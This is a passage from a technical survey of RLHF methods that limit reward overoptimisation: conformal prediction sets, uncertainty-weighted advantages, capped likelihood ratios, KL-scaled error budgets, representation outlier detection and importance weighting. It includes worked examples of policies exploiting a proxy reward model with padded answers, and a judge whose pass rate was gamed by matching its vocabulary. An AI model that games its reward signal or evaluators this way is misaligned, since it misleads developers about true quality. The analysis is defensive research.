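They first fit a pilot policy by DPO on part of the labelled comparisons. The pilot policy implies a probability for each possible label, and the miss score is minus the logarithm of that probability. The held-out comparisons then supply a threshold for an error rate $\gamma$. For a new pair of responses A and B, the prediction set contains "A wins", "B wins" or both. (It can also be empty, and Liu and colleagues then treat every reward gap as plausible.)

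A second, larger error rate, $\alpha$, applies to the rewards. A reward gap is plausible if, under the Bradley-Terry model, it gives the labels in the prediction set a total probability of at least $1-\gamma/\alpha$. To see why this works, let $R$ be the probability that the true gap gives to labels outside the set. A new label falls outside at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the time, so the average of $R$ is at most $\gamma$. Markov's inequality then gives

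$$\Pr\!\left(R>\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\right)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]}{\gamma/\alpha}\le\alpha$$

so the true gap is plausible with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

With $\alpha=0.30$ and $\gamma=0.06$, the allowed probability of a contrary label is 0.2. If the prediction set contains only "A wins", the plausible gaps are those that give A at least an 80% chance, which means a lead of at least $\log(0.8/0.2)=\log 4\approx1.39$. Training maximises the worst-case expected log-likelihood. For a policy that favours A by a margin $z\ge0$, this is

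$$0.8\log\sigma(z)+0.2\log\sigma(-z)$$

The training objective peaks at $\sigma(z)=0.8$, so the best margin is $\log4$, whereas ordinary DPO on a single label keeps increasing the margin. If the prediction set contains both labels, the best margin is zero, and the policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the two responses.

The cap limits the implied preference, but $\beta$ still determines how far the policy moves, as in ordinary DPO. At $\beta=0.1$, the value Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments, a margin of $\log4$ multiplies the odds of A over B by about a million.

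The developer must also choose $\gamma$. A low value produces many prediction sets with both labels. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences, sets with 90% nominal coverage contained 1.66 labels on average, so about two-thirds of the pairs supported neither direction. A high $\gamma$ produces more one-sided sets but lowers the cap on each. For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues chose $\gamma$ based on validation results, so $\alpha$ alone did not determine the whole budget.

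That experiment trained Qwen3-8B on Nectar, a dataset in which each prompt comes with several ranked answers. Liu and colleagues used six answers per prompt, with $\alpha=0.30$ and $\gamma=0.20$, and measured how many of the 720 possible rankings a conformal set had to include to reach a given coverage. LatentCP-DPO's sets were 2.8% smaller on average than ordinary DPO's, and its pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for DPO. On 128 prompts, a separate reward model gave LatentCP-DPO's answers a score of 0.1247 and DPO's 0.1238. These differences are too small to matter much in practice.

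The method helped more when labels were noisy. Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the HelpSteer2 labels outside the test set and trained a half-billion-parameter model. Between the fourth and eighth passes over the data, DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while LatentCP-DPO stayed near 57.4%. The settings in this test, $\alpha=0.50$ and $\gamma=0.10$, cap preferences at 80%, which suits a 20% flip rate unusually well.

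The caution has a permanent cost. Liu and colleagues construct cases in which, with probability at least 1/16, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at least a constant times

$$\frac{d}{n}+\Big(1-\frac{2\gamma}{\alpha}\Big)^2\Big(\gamma+\frac1m\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples used in training, $m$ is the number of calibration comparisons, and $d$ is the complexity of the policy class. More unlabelled examples shrink only the first term. At $\alpha=0.30$ and $\gamma=0.06$, the second term stays above $0.36\times0.06\approx0.022$ regardless of the number of calibration comparisons. One source of such bias is that training targets 80% even when people prefer A 95% of the time. The bias can be small, though. In a simulation with pairwise labels, the shortfall fell from 0.00057 with 128 examples to 0.000027 with a million, which is almost exactly its theoretical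 floor.

The sets can also be much more cautious than the developer asked for, partly because Markov's inequality is loose. In simulated rankings with known rewards, a target error rate of 30% should give coverage of at least 70%, but actual coverage was 97.5%. But the guarantee weakens quickly if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. When its label probabilities are off by 0.05 on average, the bound on the miss rate at $\alpha=0.30$ and $\gamma=0.06$ rises from 30% to 55%, though coverage in the simulations hardly changed under mild errors of this kind.

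Like the radius rules based on sample size, the method can't detect a bias the annotators share. If they like headings, the set will reliably cover a reward function that overrates padding.

### Weighting responses by interval width

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply conformal intervals to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the algorithms that compare each response with others to the same prompt. GRPO also divides the advantage by the spread of the group's scores:

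$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Dividing by $s$ puts all prompts on the same scale, but a single freak score changes the advantages of the whole group. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the prompt asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, a long and heavily formatted one scores 20, and the average of the four responses is 9. The long answer gets an advantage of 1.66 and the good one −0.15, so training makes the good answer less likely.

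Their reward model predicts a series of quantiles for the rating a response would get, and uses the median as its score. The quantiles divide the rating scale into bins that should be equally likely to contain the rating. For each held-out response, the method takes the narrowest single bin, then the narrowest block of two adjacent bins, and so on until the block includes the actual rating. The miss score is the number of bins in that block. The conformal threshold on this number then gives every new response an interval, which is wide where the predicted quantiles are far apart. The method therefore needs ratings on a scale, not just comparisons.

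Pan and colleagues convert each interval's width $\varphi_i$ into a noise variance $v_i=(\varphi_i/z)^2$, with $z=1.645$ for a 90% interval. (For normally distributed errors, half the width would be the right numerator, so the formula makes the noise variance four times too large.) They estimate the real variation in the group as $S=\max(0,\,s^2-\bar v)$ plus a tiny constant, where $\bar v$ is the average noise variance. The new advantage is

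$$\tilde A_i=\frac{S}{S+v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sqrt S}$$

The first factor is near 1 for a response with a narrow interval and near 0 for one with a very wide interval.

Suppose the long answer's interval is 16 points wide and the other three are 2 points wide. The long answer's advantage drops from 1.66 to 0.42. But the good answer's advantage falls from −0.15 to −0.21, because $\mu$ still includes the score of 20. If the long answer's interval were wider than about 22 points, the average noise would exceed the group's variance, and all four advantages would be close to zero. The formula would prevent the harmful update, but the policy would learn almost nothing from the prompt.

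Pan and colleagues tested the intervals on three datasets. They kept the half of the test responses with the least estimated uncertainty and measured how well the reward model predicted their ratings. With their method, the predictions explained 54.3% of the variance in ratings on HelpSteer, 79.4% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. Interval width seems to be a good guide to which scores are reliable on responses like the calibration data. The abstract also says the method reduces reward hacking, but Pan and colleagues report no policy training and leave such tests to future work.

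### When the responses are no longer exchangeable

GRPO samples responses from a policy that changes with every update, so they soon stop being exchangeable with the calibration set. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable. LatentCP-DPO trains on a fixed collection of responses, for which coverage can hold throughout training. But the trained policy then writes its own responses, and Liu and colleagues' upper bound on its shortfall grows when the compared responses cover the policy's responses poorly.

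The padded-answer example shows how far coverage can fall. Suppose developers know the true rewards of a large sample of the reference policy's answers. The reward model is exactly right on 99% of them, so the conformal threshold for a 5% error rate is zero, and each interval contains only the score.

| Responses | Share of intervals containing the true reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 99% |
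| Policy trained at β = 1 | 88% |
| Policy trained at β = 0.5 | 42% |
| Best of 16 from the reference policy | 85% |
| Best of 100 from the reference policy | 37% |

The last two rows involve no training. Each of the 100 candidates is exchangeable with the calibration answers, but the reward model picks a padded answer whenever there is one, and 63% of groups of 100 contain at least one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this effect, which decision theory calls the optimizer's curse. Choosing the option with the highest estimate favours overestimates, even when the estimates are right on average. Coverage can therefore average 95% while being almost zero on the responses that optimisation selects.

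Coverage that held separately for every response would solve this problem. Pan and colleagues prove that their intervals approach this coverage as data accumulate, provided the predicted quantiles become accurate. That is a strong assumption for kinds of response that rarely appear in the data.

Process reward models, which score partial solutions, provide evidence that calibration depends on where the responses come from. Developers often read the score as the chance that the language model will reach the right answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found that these scores were too optimistic, especially for weaker language models and for competition mathematics outside the reward models' training distribution. A partial solution's chance of success can depend on which language model continues it, and the reward model has no information about which one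 will. To recalibrate the scores, Park and colleagues had the language model finish each partial solution many times and counted the correct answers. This is practical in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but a developer would need fresh completions for each new policy.

### Capping the likelihood ratio at a stated risk

A developer doesn't need to estimate how training has changed the distribution of responses, because the old and new policies both give each response a probability that can be computed. Prinster and colleagues use these probabilities to correct for the shift. They start from a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose average loss is within a stated tolerance $\alpha$, and an optimised policy $\pi_1$, whose average loss may not be. The loss could be 1 for an unacceptable response and 0 for any other. They then cap the likelihood ratio between the two policies at $c$:

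$$\pi_c(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\{\pi_1(y\mid x),\ c\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\}$$

A very small $c$ gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

To choose $c$, the algorithm needs responses from the safe policy with known losses $\ell_i$. It tries caps in increasing order. At each cap it gives response $i$ the weight $w_i=\pi_c/\pi_0$ and estimates the risk as

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}$$

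where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $w_{\max}$ the largest weight a new response could have. The extra term treats the next response as the worst possible one. The search stops when the estimate exceeds $\alpha$ and returns the last cap that passed. After several rounds of training, the labelled responses come from several earlier policies, and a mixture of those policies replaces $\pi_0$ in the weights.

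To use the capped policy, the developer draws a response from $\pi_1$, keeps it with probability $\min\{1,\,c\,\pi_0/\pi_1\}$, and otherwise draws again. This needs no retraining, so the developer can change the tolerance later.

In the padded-answer example, the safe policy is the reference policy and the optimised policy is the one trained at $\beta=0.5$, which pads 58% of its answers. A padded answer counts as a loss of 1, and the tolerance is 5%. If 10 of 1,000 labelled answers are padded, the search stops at a cap of about 2.0. The capped policy gives the padded answer 4.6% of the time and the thorough one 73% of the time. Its true reward is 1.68, compared with 1.38 for the best KL coefficient. The cap does better because it limits only answers whose probability has risen sharply, and the thorough answer is barely more likely under the optimised policy than under the reference policy.

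The worst-case term matters most when there are few labels. A sample of 100 reference answers has a 37% chance of containing no padded ones, and then the labels show no losses. Even then, the search would stop at a cap of about 2.2, because $w_{\max}$ allows for a bad answer that the sample missed.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

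where $\epsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. With $\alpha=0.05$, $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the bound is 6.9%. The theorem requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute after several rounds because they depend on every possible ordering of the past data. Prinster and colleagues approximate them, and also estimate $w_{\max}$ from samples, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the procedure they ran.

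The procedure still kept losses close to or below the tolerance in the experiments. In one, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on protein design and was trained with DPO between rounds. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's constraints. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. On three tabular datasets, where an algorithm chose which examples to learn from, the method held violations to a tolerance of 20% and sometimes improved predictions. Another experiment, on medical question answering, tested a related method that filters claims and leaves the policy unchanged. None of these experiments trained a policy against a reward model learned from human preferences.

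Using the method in RLHF would require three things that a developer may not have. The starting policy must already meet the tolerance, so the method can't guarantee a risk below the starting policy's. The losses must also be real. If they came from the reward model, or from annotators who liked headings, the algorithm would control only the risk as measured by that model or those annotators. Finally, the likelihood ratios must be moderate. At a KL of 6 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues used as a target, a typical response is about 400 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. With a cap of 2, the sampler would keep about one such response in 200, and the risk estimate could depend on a few labelled responses with very large weights.

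The guarantee is also an average over prompts. A 5% loss overall could come from a 50% loss on one prompt in ten, and those prompts might be the medical ones. The guarantee also applies only to single responses drawn from the capped policy. If a developer drew 16 responses from the capped policy in the example and kept the one the reward model scored highest, that response would be padded 53% of the time. To keep the guarantee, the developer would have to calibrate the cap with best-of-16 sampling included in the optimised policy.

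## Letting distrust grow as the policy drifts

Calibration labels measure the reward model's error on responses from a particular policy, and training then changes that policy. In the padded-answer example, the average overestimate rises from 0.04 under the reference policy to 0.47 at $\beta=1$ and 2.3 at $\beta=0.5$, even though the reward model doesn't change. A budget that suits the first step of training can therefore be much too small by the thousandth, while one that suits the thousandth is needlessly strict at the first, when the proxy is nearly always right.

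Developers can use the KL divergence to track the policy's drift without labels. Ziegler and colleagues' controller held this divergence near a fixed target. If the budget for reward error instead grows with the drift, the policy can keep changing.

### A bound on the average error

Let $h$ be the size of the reward model's error on a response, $|\hat r-r^*|$. For any number $t>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]\ \le\ \frac{1}{t}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{th}\big]\Big)$$

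Wang and colleagues take this bound from the Donsker-Varadhan formula, a general result about KL divergence. The proof uses the same algebra as the optimal policy. Let $\pi_t$ be the distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{th}$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{th}\big]$$

The left-hand side can't be negative, and rearranging gives the bound.

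The second term in the bound, the log-moment, depends only on the reference policy, so only the KL divergence changes during training. A larger $t$ reduces the contribution of KL but gives more weight to the largest errors, and the best $t$ balances the two. In the padded-answer example at $\beta=0.5$, the best $t$ is about 1.27, and the bound is 2.48, compared with an actual average error of 2.3. At $\beta=1$, the bound is 0.63 and the actual error is 0.47.

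The log-moment is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on rare, large errors. At $t=1.27$, $e^{th}$ is about 161 for a padded answer and 1 for any other, so the one answer in a hundred that is padded supplies more than 60% of the average. A pilot sample with no padded answers would give an estimated log-moment of zero. The bound would then shrink toward zero as $t$ grew, however far the policy had moved.

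### A square root and a straight line

Suppose the errors under the reference policy are roughly normal, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The log-moment is then $tm+t^2s^2/2$, and the bound becomes

$$m+\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{t}+\frac{ts^2}{2}$$

This is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/s$, where it equals

$$m+s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

With $m=0.2$ and $s=0.5$, the bound is 2.2 at a KL of 8 nats and 4.2 at 32 nats. (The size of an error can't be negative, so a normal distribution suits the signed overestimate $\hat r-r^*$ better. The bound holds for that too.)

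Wang and colleagues' rule for the radius is linear instead:

$$\delta=\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This linear shape comes from treating $t$ as a constant. The slope $\alpha$ replaces $1/t$, and the base $\delta_0$ replaces the log-moment term. In the Gaussian case, each choice of $t$ gives a line that touches the square-root curve at one KL value and lies above it everywhere else.

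| KL (nats) | Best bound | Base 1.2, slope 0.125 | Base 2.2, slope 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.45 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 128 | 8.2 | 17.2 | 10.2 |

Both lines are valid bounds, as is any line with slope $\alpha > 0$ and base $m+s^2/(2\alpha)$, so the theory doesn't fix the slope. A developer who expected training to end near 8 nats would prefer the first line, and one who expected 32 would prefer the second. Either choice also requires $m$ and $s$, which come from true rewards.

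The square root isn't a safe replacement for the line because real errors may not be close to normally distributed. The padded-answer errors have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.40. With those numbers and $\beta=0.5$, the square-root formula gives 0.87, well under half the actual error. The formula fails in the most important case, when a rare response has a very high score.

Growing error is also not always a reason to stop training. If the proxy's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the best policy at a given KL raises the proxy reward by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With $s=0.5$, the growth in overestimation can cancel at most half of that gain at any KL. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' point about independent, normally distributed error.

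### KL as a gauge

Subtracting the bound from the proxy reward gives a lower limit on true reward. For a fixed $t$, that limit is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\text{constant}$$

which is the ordinary RLHF objective with $\beta=1/t$. The Donsker-Varadhan bound is thus as good an argument for a KL penalty as for a growing radius. In the normal case, the best coefficient is $s/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, or 0.125 at 8 nats and 0.0625 at 32. The total allowance for error grows with distance, but the price of each further nat falls.

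Wang and colleagues use KL only to set the radius. They treat the radius as a constant when they compute each update, so the policy gains nothing by reducing its KL. They make the familiar objection that a KL penalty leaves a faulty proxy uncorrected. But their own correction doesn't bring the policy back toward the reference as distrust grows, because a wider radius moves the policy toward equal probabilities.

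To test the rule, they trained a policy with half a billion parameters for 300 updates, using five random seeds. They compared four versions of their method, each combining a fixed or growing budget with a hard or soft bonus. The hard version gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, and the soft version shares it across the group. In the plotted curves, a growing budget did better than a fixed one, and the soft bonus with a growing budget did best.

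The soft version with a growing budget raised the gold reward by 1.43 at its peak, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, which has no correction, and 1.17 for a hard version that apparently used the fixed budget. The size of the budget's own effect is unclear, because the gap between the soft and hard versions also reflects the type of correction, and Wang and colleagues don't give peak scores for all four versions. These results come from a proxy that agreed with the gold evaluator on 85.7% of pairs. With a proxy that agreed on 95.2%, the methods' curves were much closer together.

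The slope in the best run was 10, the largest of five values tried, so a wider search might have favoured a steeper one. The budgets cover a group of 16 responses, so the fixed budget of 40 allows for an average error of 2.5 per response. The growing budget had no base term, so it started at zero, as if the reward model made no errors on the reference policy's responses. It passed the fixed budget at 4 nats. At 32.5 nats, where the gold reward peaked, the formula gives 325, or about 20 per response, although the proxy reward had risen by only 2.5 since the start. A slope that large is a tuned setting, not an estimate of reward error.

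### Outliers in the reward model's representation

KL also counts changes that don't affect quality, so a reward model's internal representation may give a more selective signal. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model that compresses each response into a short vector before scoring it. The training loss rewards vectors that predict people's preferences and penalises any other information they carry. When a policy starts to exploit this reward model, the vectors for its responses tend to be outliers.

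The 2024 method groups the policy's responses into clusters, finds the reference response nearest to the centre of each cluster, and adds up these distances, weighting each by the size of its cluster. The total jumps when outliers appear. A developer can use the jump as a warning, but still has to decide how large a jump should stop training.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a response's vector $v$ is relative to the natural spread of the reference responses:

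$$D=\sqrt{(v-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference responses' vectors. Training then uses $\hat r-\gamma D$, where the developer chooses $\gamma$.

If the representation fully separates the three kinds of answer in the example, the distance of each kind is $\sqrt{1/p-1}$, where $p$ is its probability under the reference policy. The distance is 0.67 for the brief answer, 1.53 for the thorough one and 9.95 for the padded one. With $\gamma=0.4$, the penalty takes 4.0 points off the padded answer and 0.6 off the thorough one. At $\beta=0.5$, the penalty raises the true reward from 0.74 to 1.62. If the reference policy had padded 30% of its answers, their distance would have been only 1.53, and the penalty would have had little effect.

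Miao and colleagues also derive the penalty from a worst case over plausible reward weights, much as AdvPO does. They assume a linear reward and comparisons drawn from the reference policy. In their derivation, $\gamma$ depends on the size of the plausible set, but they give no value for that size.

For monitoring, they calculate the share of responses that are outliers. If the reference vectors are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. A response counts as an outlier when a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time. In two dimensions, the cutoff is a distance of 3.03. Only the padded answer exceeds it, so the outlier share would be 1% for the reference policy, 12% at $\beta=1$ and 58% at $\beta=0.5$.

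Miao and colleagues recommend using this share to choose hyperparameters and to decide when to stop training early. A developer could, for example, raise $\gamma$ until the share stays near its starting level. This would rule out a penalty that is too weak but not one that is too strong, because a policy that has learned nothing would also produce few outliers. The 1% cutoff is a convention about false alarms and is not directly tied to how much reward error is acceptable.

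The evidence for the signal covers four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as exploits if they were overcautious, off target, wordy or repetitive, so any other kind of exploit would have counted as normal. The labelled exploits lay consistently further from the reference responses than normal responses did. However, outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were not reliably exploits, and Euclidean and cosine distances did not separate exploits from normal responses even in InfoRM's representation.

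The distance worked better than KL as a penalty in comparisons judged by GPT-4. With the same reward model and a Llama 2 policy, it won 57% to 13% on prompts that tested helpfulness and 30% to 24% on prompts that tested harmlessness, with the rest tied. Against no penalty, it won only 28% to 24% on helpfulness and 39% to 16% on harmlessness. On helpfulness, then, the distance beat KL mostly because the KL penalty made responses less helpful.

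### Support in the reward model's training data

Developers can also check directly whether the policy's responses resemble those the reward model learned from. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* proposes behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). The reward model keeps its original language-modelling head, which learns to predict the next token in the preference data. A token is unsupported if this head gives it zero probability in its context.

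BSPO changes the value function, which estimates the reward that will follow from each token. It sets the value of an unsupported token to the lowest possible return and applies the usual rule to supported tokens. Distrust is therefore all or nothing for each token, and the total grows only if the policy produces more unsupported tokens. If a policy uses only supported tokens, BSPO doesn't change their values. The paper proves that, under idealised training, the policy improves steadily until it is the best supported policy.

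In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the data for three smaller proxies. The proxies agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses, but on only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would score 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as ordinary training continued. BSPO kept them rare and reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies. It also kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to overoptimise.

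The zero threshold needs adjusting in practice, because a language model gives nearly every token a nonzero probability. When Wang and colleagues reran BSPO in their own setup, they counted a token as unsupported if its probability was below 0.0001 and set its value to −15. The threshold can matter a lot in long responses. If there is a 0.1% chance of drawing a token below the threshold at each position, 18% of 200-token responses drawn from the data distribution itself would contain at least one.

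In that rerun, BSPO's gold reward peaked at 0.96, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO. A version of InfoRM reached 0.87, but it kept the ordinary proxy's scores and added only a small penalty from InfoRM's representation, so it wasn't a full test of that method. Wang and colleagues report searching over settings for their own method but using a single setting each for BSPO and InfoRM. The results are more useful for showing how poorly thresholds transfer between experiments than for judging which signal is best.

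BSPO would not penalise the padded answer. Padded answers appear in the preference data, so every token in them has support. The method guards against responses unlike anything in the data and, as its paper acknowledges, relies on the reward model being accurate within the data. New prompts are also a problem because the data may contain no supported response to them.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

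Developers can also respond to drift by correcting what the model learns from its preference data, leaving the penalty alone. Off-policy correction gives more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to write. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama proposed such a correction for reward models in 2025. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, apply the idea to DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. They multiply the loss on each pair by

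$$w=\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

and cap the result at a chosen maximum. If training has made both responses half as likely as they were, the pair counts a quarter as much. The policy then has less reason to keep adjusting to comparisons between responses it no longer gives.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that DPO needs this because its built-in restraint weakens as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Near the reference policy, part of the DPO loss acts like a KL penalty, but that equivalence requires responses from the current policy, and the data come from the reference policy. In a problem with four possible actions, they compared the direction in which this part of the loss pushes the policy with that of a true KL penalty. The two agreed at high $\beta$ but could point in opposite directions at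 low $\beta$. With the weights, they stayed closely aligned. They also report that weighting reduced overoptimisation in language models, especially at low $\beta$.

Reweighting helps with only some of a separate reward model's errors. At $\beta=0.5$ in the example, a comparison between the thorough and padded answers would get a weight of 62, and one between the brief and thorough answers a weight of 0.15. A reward model too simple to fit every comparison at once would improve, because it would prioritize the heavily weighted ones. But if annotators liked the padding, reweighting would not help, because their mistaken labels would count for more.

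Reweighting also increases sampling error. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, the weighted data are worth about $e^{-4\,\mathrm{KL}}$ times as many comparisons as the original data. At 1 nat, 100,000 comparisons would be worth about 1,800, and at 2 nats about 34. The cap prevents a few pairs from dominating, but it leaves part of the drift uncorrected, and the developer has to choose where to set it.

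## Why the budget cannot be tuned on the reward model it guards

The cap on those weights has to be chosen, as do $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\delta$. The easiest way to choose each one is to train a policy at several values and keep the policy that the reward model scores highest. At least in theory, this procedure favours the least cautious value tried, however good the reward model is.

### The proof for the KL coefficient

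Let $\eta=1/\beta$, so that a larger $\eta$ means more trust. For a single prompt, the optimal policy is $\pi_\eta(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta\hat r(y)}/Z(\eta)$. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\eta$ is the policy's average proxy reward, so

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\log\pi_\eta(y)=\hat r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[\hat r]$$

For any function $f$ of the response, it follows that

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[f]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}\big[f\,(\hat r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[\hat r])\big]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(f,\hat r)$$

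When $f$ is the true reward, this is the covariance that turns negative where overoptimisation begins. When $f$ is the proxy reward itself, the covariance becomes a variance:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[\hat r]=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\eta}(\hat r)\ \ge\ 0$$

With many prompts, the derivative is the average of the per-prompt variances. It is zero only if the reward model gives all possible responses to each prompt the same score. Otherwise, lowering $\beta$ raises the proxy reward, whether the true reward rises or falls.

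In the padded-answer example, the variance is 0.28 under the reference policy, 0.85 at $\beta=1$ and 1.29 at $\beta=0.5$. A developer who compared coefficients of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 by proxy reward would choose 0.5. A developer who also tried 0.25 would choose 0.25, which has a proxy reward of 3.98 but a true reward of 0.02.

Real training can depart from this pattern, as in Brown and colleagues' sweep, where proxy reward rose and then fell. Tuning on proxy reward might then select a middle value, but only because the optimiser worked best there, which doesn't show where the reward model is wrong.

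### Other penalties and limits

The argument for $\lambda$ needs no calculus. Let $F(\pi)$ be the usual objective, proxy reward minus the KL penalty, and let $G(\pi)\ge0$ be the average uncertainty of the policy's responses. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that maximises $F-\lambda G$. Then

$$F(\pi_\lambda)-\lambda G(\pi_\lambda)\ \le\ F(\pi_\lambda)\ \le\ F(\pi_0)$$

because $\pi_0$ maximises $F$. So $\lambda=0$ wins whether the developer compares policies by the usual objective or gives each one its own penalised score. (Raw proxy reward, without the KL term, can rise with $\lambda$ if the uncertain responses mostly have low scores. The developer would then choose a large $\lambda$, but again for a reason unrelated to true reward.)

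The worst-case reward over a set that contains the proxy can't exceed the proxy reward, which can't exceed its own maximum, so a radius of zero also scores highest. Likewise, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that loosening a limit on distance can't lower the best attainable proxy reward, because every policy allowed before is still allowed.

The table applies these results to the padded-answer example.

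| Setting | Values compared | Proxy's choice | True reward | Best choice | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.5 | 1.38 |
| Uncertainty coefficient, at β = 0.5 | 0, 2, 4 | 0 | 0.74 | 4 | 1.76 |
| Radius, worst-case value, no KL penalty | 0, 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Candidates in best-of-n | 1, 8, 100 | 100 | 0.73 | 8 | 1.79 |

Any rule based only on the comparisons, reward model and ensemble gives the same $\beta$ to two developers who share all three, even if it combines the ensemble's disagreement, the KL divergence and the amount of data. Suppose the first developer's users value padded answers at 4 and the second's value them at 0. This could happen if annotators never saw a padded answer, or if they liked headings and only the first developer's users agree with them. The second developer needs a $\beta$ of about 1.33. At that value,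 the first gets a true reward of 1.65, when a looser budget could bring it close to 4.

No rule can suit both developers without information about what users value. Earlier projects might provide this outside evidence, for example if padded answers had always turned out badly in them.

### Judges that share the proxy's errors

Few developers would knowingly tune a budget on the reward model's own scores. It is easier to do so indirectly, with a judge that makes some of the same mistakes. Let $v$ be the judge's score. By the derivative above, the judge's average score changes with $\eta$ at the rate

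$$\mathrm{Cov}(v,\hat r)=\mathrm{Cov}(r^*,\hat r)+\mathrm{Cov}(v-r^*,\hat r)$$

The last term is the covariance of the judge's error with the proxy reward. If it is zero under the policies being compared, the judge's score peaks where the true reward does, even if the judge is noisy or too strict. If it is positive, the judge's score peaks later than the true reward or never peaks.

Suppose a judge scores the brief and thorough answers correctly but gives the padded answer 1, an error a quarter the size of the proxy's. Its score peaks at $\beta\approx0.85$, where the true reward is 1.31 instead of 1.38. If the judge gives the padded answer 2, an error half the size of the proxy's, its score keeps rising as $\beta$ falls. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons could easily share that much of the proxy's error. Holding out some prompts doesn't solve this, because the shared error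 carries over to new prompts.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production case in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the quality of a model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision at identifying defects did not change.

The ensemble that supplies the penalty is a poor guide to how large the penalty should be. Ranking policies by the ensemble's mean score less the KL penalty favours $\lambda=0$, while ranking them by least disagreement favours the largest $\lambda$, because average uncertainty never rises as $\lambda$ grows. Scoring the policies with a model held out of the ensemble helps with errors that come from a random seed. If one model in five overrates padding by chance, the held-out model probably won't share the error. But if all five learned from annotators who liked headings,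 the held-out model will overrate headings too.

A gold evaluator can also lose some of its independence through reuse. Wang and colleagues tune their settings and report their final scores with the evaluator that labelled the proxy's training pairs, and their design also uses it to calibrate the pilot radius. As they state, it never enters a policy update, but it still influences the results through selection. For the soft version with a growing budget, they searched 20 combinations of five slopes and four temperatures. The main result they report for each method is its peak gold reward during training, measured every five updates for 300 updates. They hold out 512 prompts for validation and describe no separate set for the final comparison.

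### The optimiser's curse

The optimiser's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), applies to settings as well as responses, so the setting with the best measured result tends to be worse than it looks.

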